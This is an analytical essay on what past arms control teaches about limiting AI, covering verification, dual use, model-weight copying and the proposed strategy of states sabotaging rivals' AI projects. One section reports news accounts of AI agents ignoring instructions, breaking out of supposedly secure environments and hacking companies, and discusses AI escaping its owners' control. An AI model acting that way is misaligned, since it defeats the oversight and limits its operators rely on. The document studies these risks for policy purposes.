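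Investigating an attack is easier, because there are victims and samples to examine. According to CBW Events (2025), the working group's members found common ground in August 2025 on the need for some way to investigate alleged use. The UN secretary-general can already send experts, but they need the consent of the country they want to visit. SIPRI reports that the United States has invited other governments to join a project that would use AI to help monitor the convention. Better analysis of trade, publications and satellite images might give inspectors a reason to choose one laboratory out of 500, but they would still need the right to go inside.

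## Which conditions behind past restraint does AI meet, and which does it lack?

Several scholars have looked for general rules to explain why governments gave up gas and germ weapons but kept nuclear ones. These rules mostly predict that a treaty limiting AI would fail, but much depends on which use of AI it covers.

### Wanting restraint and managing it

Lamberth and Scharre argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control succeeds when states want it (desirability) and can make it work (feasibility).

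States want to restrain a weapon when its horribleness outweighs its military value. Horribleness covers the suffering a weapon causes, the danger to civilians, and the threat to political order or to stability between rivals. Nuclear weapons are much more horrible than gas, but a state gains much more from owning them, so governments kept the bomb and mostly gave up gas. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof separately listed what makes a weapon easy or hard to regulate. Both treated effectiveness as arguably the most important factor.

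A weapon's effectiveness doesn't alone determine whether armies use it. Gas would give many armies some advantage, because troops who expect it must fight in masks that narrow their view and spoil their aim, yet few armies use it. A ban is also easier to accept when a less cruel weapon does the same job. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently but still allowed armies to dazzle an enemy temporarily, and the ban has held so far.

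A limit is feasible only if the parties have a clear line between what they may and may not do, can keep to it, and can see whether others are keeping to it. It also helps if few countries have to agree. "No gas" is a clear line. "No bombing of cities" was fairly clear too, but aircrews could break it by accident, as German bombers did in August 1940 when they flew off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. The missile treaties between Washington and Moscow had far more complicated rules and still worked for years, partly because only two governments had to agree and the rules applied in peacetime.

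Fear of an enemy's response matters more than a treaty's legal status. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Countries sometimes show restraint without a treaty. Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet during the First World War after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with one.

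This test explains old cases better than it predicts new ones, because nobody has a scale for horribleness. A scholar who already knows how a case ended can usually find enough horribleness, or too little, to explain the outcome.

### What else an inspector sees

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe offer a theory that is easier to prove wrong. They treat dual use as a matter of degree and measure it by how easily an outsider can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. If the two versions look alike, outsiders must inspect closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also widely used, close inspection reveals military and commercial secrets unrelated to the treaty, so governments refuse it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of similar versions and wide use a "dead zone" for arms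 control.

They checked the theory against 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships: the 1922 Washington treaty, with no inspectors |
| Military version hard to recognise | Uranium enrichment: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with inspectors | Anti-satellite weapons, drones and cyber weapons: almost no limits. Biology: a ban without inspectors |

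Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. American officials thought a ban would need inspections, but they feared what Soviet inspectors might learn about American satellites. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the two governments let each other's inspectors into missile bases, so distrust alone cannot explain why the satellite talks failed.

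A technology can also become easier to control. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, largely because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s only the missiles were in silos, so American intelligence could tell the two apart, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, because the difference between a military and a civilian system may lie entirely in its software, and armies and companies will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that states limit what they do with AI rather than what they own, but other states would then discover a violation only after the damage was done. AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied, and they left out anything that merely improves other weapons, so their prediction about AI extends the theory beyond the cases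 that support it. I still expect governments to guard their AI systems at least as closely as their satellites.

### How often anyone checks

Most arms control agreements have had little oversight. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the top level, an independent body has the right to check what states report. At the two middle levels, states either report on themselves without verification or may only raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the bottom level, which has no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, including New START.

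The analysis came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026, and it gives minor and major agreements equal weight. A lack of oversight also doesn't mean that an agreement failed. The 1922 naval treaty had no inspectors because spies could recognise a battleship under construction by its guns and armour. The figures are more discouraging for AI because spies can't identify software by sight in the same way.

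Wan and colleagues blame the decline in verified agreements on politics. They think states accept inspectors when they have some trust in each other and are highly vulnerable to each other. They compare military AI with biological weapons, but they take hope from the treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. In 2007 a group of states that had grown tired of talks in which any country could block a decision agreed on the goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and let campaign groups take part. The ban now has 111 members. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions.

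A treaty like this can make a weapon disreputable, and that might be enough to restrain the use of some autonomous weapons. It would do much less about a race to superintelligence, where the danger comes from the few countries most likely to stay out of the treaty.

### Value to armies and companies

AI's military usefulness is closest to that of nuclear weapons. It can help with intelligence, cyberattacks, targeting and supply, and no government expects to replace it with something less objectionable. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a 2025 paper on why competitors fail to cooperate, makes the full pessimistic case. It compares AI with nuclear weapons and with chemical and biological weapons on eight points, including strategic value, verification, stigma and the cost of entry, and rates AI as the hardest to control on every one.

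Some of the ratings are too simple. The paper groups chemical and biological weapons together and says that outsiders can observe the facilities for both, but Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program, disproves this. It also says that nuclear weapons gave decades of warning, although less than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. "AI" is too broad a category for a single rating of military value. An army would lose a great deal by giving up AI altogether, but very little by promising never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own.

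AI has far greater commercial value than any weapon in the earlier treaties, and a company's most dangerous model may also be its best product. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), Daniel Poneman, a former American deputy energy secretary, mentions an estimate of $14 quadrillion for the whole business opportunity. That is more than a hundred times the world's annual output, and Poneman warns that the figure is very uncertain. The nearest precedent is biotechnology, where drug companies resisted inspections that might expose their trade secrets.

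Limits on AI could therefore cost a country more with every year they last. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that they resemble environmental treaties in this respect. The paper also examined how earlier agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris climate agreement end. None set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse, and they mainly explain how a single state may leave. Governments that gave up economic growth for safety would probably want to know in advance what evidence would let them lift the limits.

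### Telling permitted from forbidden uses

Peaceful and hostile uses are hard to tell apart in AI, as they are in biology, and AI may be the harder case. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but they have to judge the purpose of a laboratory that grows anthrax from the amount it grows and the equipment it has. An AI model that finds weaknesses in software so that the software's owner can repair them can, unmodified, find the same weaknesses for an attacker.

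Negotiators have sometimes avoided such problems by limiting something easier to see. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whatever warhead they carried. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that a treaty could likewise ban all small armed drones, so that nobody would have to find out which ones use AI. This would work only for AI in a recognisable machine. Hickey (2024), whom Hatz reviews, draws on the INF Treaty to argue that engineers should make permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart, as silos once did for missiles.

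### Who can build it, and who can copy it

Only a handful of rich companies can afford to train the most capable AI models, because the compute used for leading models grew about ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022 (Lamberth and Scharre). *The Tragedy of Productivity* lists AI's entry barriers as low, but they are high for these models. In this respect frontier AI is closer to nuclear weapons, and an agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier development.

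However, the barriers to matching an existing AI capability fall quickly. From 2012 to 2021, the compute needed to reach a fixed standard on one well-known image recognition test halved every nine months. At that rate, a system that needs 16,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its American rivals with a model that performed nearly as well as theirs and had cost much less to train. A treaty between two governments might therefore control a given capability for a few years, after which many more countries and companies would have to join.

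Copying shortens that time further. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Nuclear fission requires rare materials, but a model spreads cheaply once someone releases its weights, as *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes. Freely available equivalents of GPT-3, a text model, and DALL·E, an image model, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA model, but someone leaked it on an internet forum. By late 2026 the best freely available models were only months behind the leading ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* observes that companies often want their models to spread because they make money that way.

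Among earlier weapons, only microbes copy themselves, and even they need skilled handling. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A thief still needs chips to run a stolen model, and a great many to run thousands of copies at once. Copying therefore matters most when trying to keep AI from small groups who want help with a weapon, and less in a contest between states with huge data centres.

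### Rules for a moving target

Lamberth and Scharre think the best comparison for AI's speed of change is the period from 1868 to 1938, when the leading powers met more than 15 times to discuss limits on new weapons. The powers often guessed wrong about how the weapons would develop. The 1899 ban on gas covered only gas released from projectiles, so Germany could claim it complied at Ypres in 1915, when it released chlorine from cylinders. Another rule required submarines to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which exposed them to attack by armed merchant ships.

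AI changes faster than submarines did, but armed forces still take years to absorb a new technology into their training, doctrine and routines. Perry World House argues that the speed of this absorption is what matters for reducing risk. An agreement reached now could therefore outlast several generations of models. The argument is convincing for military uses such as nuclear command, where officers distrust anything new. It is less convincing for dangers that don't depend on how quickly armies adopt AI, because a terrorist can use a new model on the day of its release, and a company can use one for AI research even sooner.

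Broad wording helps a treaty survive technical change. The ban on blinding lasers, like the chemical convention, defines prohibited weapons by their purpose, and it sets no limit on a laser's power. States have also found it easier to give up some weapons, such as nuclear weapons on the seabed, before their armed forces came to rely on them.

### Waiting for a disaster

A disaster can help bring about restraint, but it seems to be neither necessary nor enough. Many of the writers in Hatz's review think AI lacks the shared alarm that followed Hiroshima, but they probably overrate what that alarm achieved. It led to the Baruch Plan, which failed, and then to an arms race. The Cuban missile crisis did more, although no city was destroyed. Within ten months Washington and Moscow had agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban. Governments also agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without a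 disaster like the gas attacks of the First World War.

People also have to agree on what lesson to draw from a disaster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile destroyed a school in Minab. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a *Military Times* investigation that found an AI targeting system had probably relied on old data that still listed the school as a military site. They see this as a failure of war at machine speed. An officer could answer that outdated information led to deaths long before AI, as in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on old maps.

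In a race to superintelligence, a disaster that convinced countries of the danger might come too late for them to learn from it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also reviews, doubt that the major powers will agree on much until they share some idea of what a stable balance in AI would look like. The Cold War powers eventually shared such an idea about nuclear weapons, because each could still retaliate after an attack. A country that falls far behind in AI may have no comparable ability to retaliate.

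### Private companies in charge

Governments built the first atomic bombs and owned everything connected with them, whereas private companies lead AI development. Poneman thinks it is already too late for governments to monopolise AI. Even so, a US congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

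The nuclear scholar Rebecca Gibbons thinks comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are misdirecting policy. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) sees a similar concentration of power in the heads of AI companies, who decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions. But the harm from a released model comes later, through what other people do with it, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent public release. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with these dangers, and a new Manhattan Project would do nearly the opposite.

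The Manhattan Project is also a weak argument for racing. Its scientists feared a German bomb, but the work continued after American investigators had good evidence, by the end of 1944, that Germany was nowhere near building one.

Private ownership has some precedent in arms control. The chemical convention reaches thousands of private plants because its members must pass laws that bind their own companies. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. Perry World House sees an advantage in commercial development because some of the standards and testing methods are already public, so negotiators can refer to them without exposing a secret programme. There is no precedent, however, for a government having to police a few companies that it depends on for its most important strategic technology.

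### A weapon that may disobey

Some AI systems already look for ways around their orders. Warheads have no aims of their own, and although microbes can infect the side that releases them, which is one reason armies disliked them, they do not try to evade orders. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, September 2026) cites a series of news reports of AI agents that ignored instructions, broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed, sits on the board of a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, and argues that safety should be a shared priority for the United States and China.

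This danger makes a treaty harder to keep, because a state could break it without meaning to. It might also give rivals a reason to want a treaty. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives three reasons why even the winner of an AI race could regret racing. An AI that escapes control threatens everyone, including its owner. Nobody knows in advance who will win. And a lead may not last, because rivals can steal or rediscover the technology.

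The paper nevertheless describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. This does not fit well with its claim that winning could be worse than not racing. Suppose, for example, that the winner gains 10 and the loser nothing, that each side gains 3 if both hold back, and that each side loses 100 if control of the AI is lost. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of losing control is the same whether one side races or both do.

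| What a side can expect if... | 2% risk of losing control | 10% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 7.8 | −1 |
| Both race | 2.9 | −5.5 |
| It holds back while the other races | −2 | −10 |

At a 2% risk, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and this is a true prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, a side that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because that yields 3 and racing yields −1, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race. The best choice begins to depend on the rival at a risk of about 6%. Above that level, fear of losing control gives the two sides a common interest in restraint, but each will act on it only if it is confident that the other will hold back. Schelling found the same pattern in the fear of surprise attack.

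Restraint would require both governments to believe that the risk is high, but neither can demonstrate it to the other as plainly as a nuclear test demonstrates a bomb. *The Tragedy of Productivity* concedes that its argument is weaker if leaders ignore the danger or think they can control it.

The paper also scores the difficulty of cooperation by rating five conditions from 10 to 10,000 and taking their geometric mean. A race to superintelligence scores 3,981 and nuclear rivalry 1,000. The first score is about four times the second, not orders of magnitude higher as the paper says. The scores add little to the judgements behind them, since a tenfold change in a single rating changes a score by a factor of about 1.6.

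### Companies that ask for limits

People building AI have begun to ask for restraint. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Hyams). The same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed similar views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei opposed a general pause but proposed laws that would, among other things, make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

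Chemical companies also supported limits on their own industry, but these cost them little. A slowdown would cost AI companies a great deal, so their request for one is more surprising. They may still be sincere even though they keep racing in the meantime, because a company that would lose by slowing down alone can want everyone to slow down together. It may also want rules that protect its lead.

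Politicians in both the US and China have reasons to refuse an AI moratorium. The Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge to China. Chinese experts cited in the state-run newspaper Global Times described both the American call to slow down and the refusal to stop as attempts to contain China and preserve American dominance (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). The Soviet Union said much the same about the Baruch Plan. An American proposal would be more believable if it slowed American companies before Chinese ones, or at least equally.

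Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, drew a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history in 2019, arguing that established norms can slow a weapon's spread and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. The ABM Treaty is a good example of what experts can do. American scientists and strategists spent much of the 1960s explaining to Soviet colleagues why missile defences could be dangerous. Many Soviet officials then thought defences were obviously good. AI researchers in the United States and China read each other's papers and share many worries, so they start with an advantage.

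Maas was less hopeful about accidents. Complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw. Sociologists call these failures "normal accidents". Maas expected many military AI systems to have this weakness and thought promises of "meaningful human control" were largely inadequate. Experts may therefore do more good by persuading governments to keep AI out of a few especially dangerous roles than by assuring them that humans will supervise it.

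The table compares AI with the three older kinds of weapon. The last column also names the closest precedent.

| Condition | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | Very high, mainly as a deterrent | Low for most armies | Low against a protected enemy | Very high overall, low for some uses; nuclear |
| Commercial value | Moderate, mostly electricity | High | High, but not from the weapons | Extremely high; biological |
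| Telling permitted from forbidden uses | Possible with inspectors | Very hard | Possible with inspectors | Very hard; biological |
| Capable actors | Few states | Many states, perhaps small groups | Many states, some groups | Few at the frontier, many behind it; nuclear, then biological |
| Ease of copying | Low | High once someone has the microbe | Moderate | Very high once the weights are out; biological |
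| Speed of change | Fast until about 1960, then slower | Fast | Slow | Very fast; the new weapons of 1868–1938 |
| Shared disaster | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None in war since 1945 on a large scale | First World War | None that people agree on; biological |
| Who leads development | Governments | Governments for weapons, companies for the science | Governments for weapons, companies for the chemicals | Companies; no close precedent |
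| Could it act against its owner? | Only by accident | It can infect its owner's side | The wind can blow it back | Yes, by working around instructions; no close precedent |

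## Could threats of sabotage restrain a race to superintelligence?

If a government doubts that its rival would keep a treaty on AI, it could instead threaten to sabotage the rival's most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

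### From spying to air strikes

The proposal starts from the fear that a rival could use superintelligence to disarm everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. A government therefore has a reason to stop the rival's project whether or not it expects the rival to keep control.

The United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and a lead that short would not normally let either dominate the other. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a short lead could suddenly become a long one. They worry about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. If this made research ten times faster, a country that started six months before its rival would have done five years' worth of ordinary research by the time the rival began.

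Governments would respond in stages, first spying, then covertly spoiling a rival's training runs, then launching open cyberattacks, then physically striking data centres, and finally threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each stage would give the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is realistic because the largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is also lax, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt.

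Several measures are meant to keep sabotage from escalating. Governments would tell each other which projects they would attack and how far they would go. They would build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians, and would avoid fortifying them heavily. Inspections would help governments tell a bid for dominance from a data centre that serves ordinary customers. Leaving data centres exposed would be similar to what the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1972, when they agreed to leave most of their territory without missile defences.

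### Attacking early instead of hitting back

Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power lets its rival keep nuclear weapons and threatens to retaliate if the rival uses them. Under MAIM, a government would attack while its rival was still building superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this, and compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

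Strategists call a threat to make a project fail "deterrence by denial", and a threat to make the other side suffer for it "deterrence by punishment". David Abecassis applies this distinction in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. Most of the escalation ladder is denial, but the top is punishment, which is much more likely to lead to war.

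In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND strategist Michael Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic that kept the Cold War stable. Neither superpower could disarm the other by striking first, so neither had to hurry. But a government that relies on sabotage may lose its chance by waiting, since a rival with superintelligence could presumably stop the attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics shouldn't judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation. They want it to last only some years, until governments can agree on something easier to verify. This fairly answers anyone who rejects MAIM merely because it differs from MAD, but governments would still be under pressure to act early.

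### Seeing what the rival is doing

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments cannot observe each other's progress well enough for deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms may matter just as much, as DeepSeek's success in early 2025 showed. Intelligence agencies might also miss a breakthrough because it comes too fast for them to report, or because it happens in one of many laboratories spread over several sites. Spying can make matters worse, because an agent who measures a rival's progress can also steal the rival's work. A country that fears sabotage also has good reason to pretend that it is behind.

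According to Arnold, the United States might attack China by mistake after seeing it stockpile chips for a national cloud service, or it might miss a new model design and do nothing.

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones, even with good intelligence. Suppose one in 50 large AI projects is a real bid for dominance, and analysts correctly flag 90% of these but wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 dangerous ones and 49 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the alarms would be false. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever what analysts are looking for is rare.

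Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would improve visibility. The uncertainty would indeed exist without MAIM, but a government that has promised to attack early is more likely to act on a false alarm. Abecassis points out that using the threat of sabotage to persuade a rival to admit inspectors is circular, because a government can't make a convincing threat against a project until it knows what the project is, and it may learn that only from inspectors.

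Even with perfect information, a government that saw its rival about to build superintelligence might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Arnold's objection therefore largely stands, though it would be weaker if the most dangerous projects continued to need enormous data centres and governments found a reliable way to monitor the chips in them.

### Drawing the line

Hendrycks has proposed that rivals sabotage a project in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. He expects such a project to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

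Abecassis thinks this is almost the last moment at which anyone could act. The moment is also hard to identify, because AI companies automate their research gradually and no single step seems to justify a bombing. A government can't simply forbid work on automated research either, because any model that gets better at programming probably gets better at AI research too. Engineers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it new tools, sometimes in ways its developers did not foresee.

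Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between full automation and superintelligence. They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a very destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat by shutting down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave.

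They are right about vagueness in general. Schelling's rocking boat works as a threat because nobody knows when it will tip over. Their example is less convincing, because everyone notices a national blackout, while outsiders may not notice when AI goes from doing 80% of a company's research to 90%. Mazarr sees little sign so far that either Washington or Beijing thinks the competition has a threshold for attack.

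The two sides partly agree. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states may need earlier red lines, which inspections would make possible. Abecassis would draw them at making advanced chips or gathering large amounts of compute in one place. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, but limiting them would also delay useful AI. This approach would be much closer to arms control than to the original proposal.

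### Stopping a project or slowing it down

A nuclear missile that gets through will certainly destroy its target. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that anyone can be nearly as confident about sabotaging AI. Companies can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere, and future methods may let them spread training over many sites. Engineers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they could go back to the last good copy. Abecassis reports that in the war games he had seen, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them.

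Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that fears sabotage has to spend money and time on protection, and it may avoid the riskiest kinds of research if those are the most likely to provoke an attack. If both countries lose a year to sabotage, researchers have another year to work on safety.

But an attack can slow a rival without deterring it, especially in a close race. Suppose one country leads by six months and an attack sets it back nine. The attacker now leads by three months and has become the obvious next target. Both countries might tolerate this for a while, as the players did in the war games. Yet Hendrycks and Khoja also say that if a rival kept fortifying its project and refused to negotiate, other states would have proof of its hostility and could justifiably consider further steps, which means their argument then relies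 on the threat of war.

Wildeford and Delaney also think that attacks on AI projects would be hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this doesn't matter, because a ruined training run delays the project whoever ruined it. This is correct for a single act of sabotage, but they also hope that states could use small early attacks to warn a rival that it had crossed a line. The rival would miss the warning if it blamed its own engineers, and it might retaliate against the wrong country.

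### The danger of provoking a war

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised the most serious objection in 2025, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Threatening to try, they argued, would leave each country watching the other with near paranoia, in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

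An attacker would also have to expect retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of falling behind in AI to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders might count on that and keep racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression, because the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor. They expect other governments to agree once they understand the stakes. Perhaps they will, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a government whose data centres are on fire will decide how to respond by its own view of who started it. If each side also expects the other to attack soon, each has a reason to attack first, as Schelling showed in 1958 using the example of vulnerable bombers.

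Their better reply is that a race without MAIM might lead to sabotage anyway, with no agreed escalation ladder and no warning. This has some support. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers of racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches capable people at all mental work. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* analyses a game between the United States and China. In its simplest version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other. The American analyst Jacob Stokes wrote in 2026 that if China were about to reach AGI first through a surprise breakthrough, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres.

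So MAIM may well describe what frightened governments would do, but that does not mean that planning to do it would make them safer. Governments could prevent some misunderstandings by discussing in advance what would provoke an attack, and they could do this without adopting the rest of the proposal.

Some critics want governments to do nearly the opposite. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to protect its AI industry, and to prepare defences against new weapons that AI might give its adversaries. Both plans copy a part of nuclear history that MAIM leaves out, the ability to survive an attack. But Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive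 gradually and unevenly, so that no country gets a sudden, comprehensive advantage. If AI research speeds up as sharply as some forecasters expect, protecting data centres will not help the country that falls behind.

### What a first strike has to be worth

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a simple model to compare a nuclear standoff with a race to AGI. David Tan, a finance scholar, first circulated the model in December 2025. In the nuclear case, a government thinks about attacking an enemy that also has nuclear weapons. Let p be the chance that the attack disarms the enemy, V the value of winning, D the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and I the cost of attacking. If the government waits, nothing changes, and the model counts this as zero. Attacking pays only if

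pV − (1 − p)D − I > 0, which means V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p.

Suppose I is 1 and D is 100. If p, the chance of disarming the enemy, is 10%, the prize must be worth more than 910 to justify an attack. If p is 90%, the prize only has to be worth more than about 12. A secure second strike deters an attack by keeping p low and D high.

Now suppose that two governments are racing to deploy AGI, and the winner takes the whole prize, V. Let p be the chance that the AGI works safely, D the damage to each country if it does not, and I the cost of deployment. The government that deploys first can expect pV − (1 − p)D − I. The one that waits gets no prize but suffers the same damage if its rival's AGI goes wrong, so it can expect −(1 − p)D. The expected damage is the same either way, so it cancels out, and deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I / p.

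| Chance of success (p) | A nuclear first strike pays if the prize exceeds | Deploying AGI before the rival pays if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 10 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |

If D doubles, the thresholds for a nuclear strike nearly double, while those for AGI stay the same. Tan concludes that fear of a shared catastrophe would not slow the race at all. With a prize of 50 and a 50% chance that the AGI is safe, a government that deploys first can expect to lose 26, so it would be better off if nobody built AGI. But it expects to lose 50 if its rival deploys instead, so it goes ahead. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region".

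The incentive to race is stronger if each government trusts its own engineers more than the other's. Suppose a government thinks its AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. It would then rather deploy first, even if AGI were worth nothing, to keep the rival from doing so. The larger the possible disaster, the more it would want to deploy first.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumption that a government that waits will face its rival's AGI, whereas in the nuclear model waiting brings peace. If the nuclear model also assumed that the enemy would certainly attack, the case for waiting would be much weaker there too. In a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, both sides can choose whether to race. As Tan describes it, they can settle into stable cooperation once the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being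 first. Tan replies that the race is already under way, but the dispute is over whether it can still be stopped, and the AGI model assumes that it can't.

The result also depends on the loser getting almost nothing. If a treaty guaranteed each country half the gains, neither would have a reason to hurry. Tan suggests combining such a treaty with inspections.

Tan's game leaves out sabotage, and adding it can change whether racing is the best choice. In an example with the same prize of 50 and 50% chance of safety, a government can attack its rival's project, but doing so loses it 10 through retaliation and lost trade. If the attack works, nobody deploys AGI. If it fails, the rival does. When the attack has an 80% chance of working, the government's expected loss is 20, which is better than the 26 it would expect to lose by deploying first. When the chance is only 50%, its expected loss is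 35, so racing is better. The two options are equal at a 68% chance. If the expected loss from retaliation is above 26, sabotage is worse than racing even if it is certain to work. Sabotage could therefore restrain the race, but only if it is reliable and the victim's response is mild.

### Reactors and centrifuges

States have attacked nuclear programmes several times, which gives some idea of how reliable sabotage is. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, argues that the raid delayed Iraq's technical progress but strengthened its resolve, although for many years people had cited it as proof that preventive attacks work. She argues that Iraq had been drifting towards the option of a bomb but had no proper weapons programme until after the raid, when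 Saddam Hussein started the secret one that inspectors uncovered in 1991. The attack closed off the plutonium route and forced Iraq onto the slower one of enriching uranium, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Only defeat in the Gulf War and those inspections ended the programme.

Israel had a better result in Syria, where in September 2007 it destroyed a reactor that the government was secretly building with North Korean help. Syria never rebuilt it. Israel said nothing in public, which made it easier for President Assad not to retaliate. Syria also had only one such reactor and depended on foreigners to build it, whereas the United States and China each have many AI data centres and engineers.

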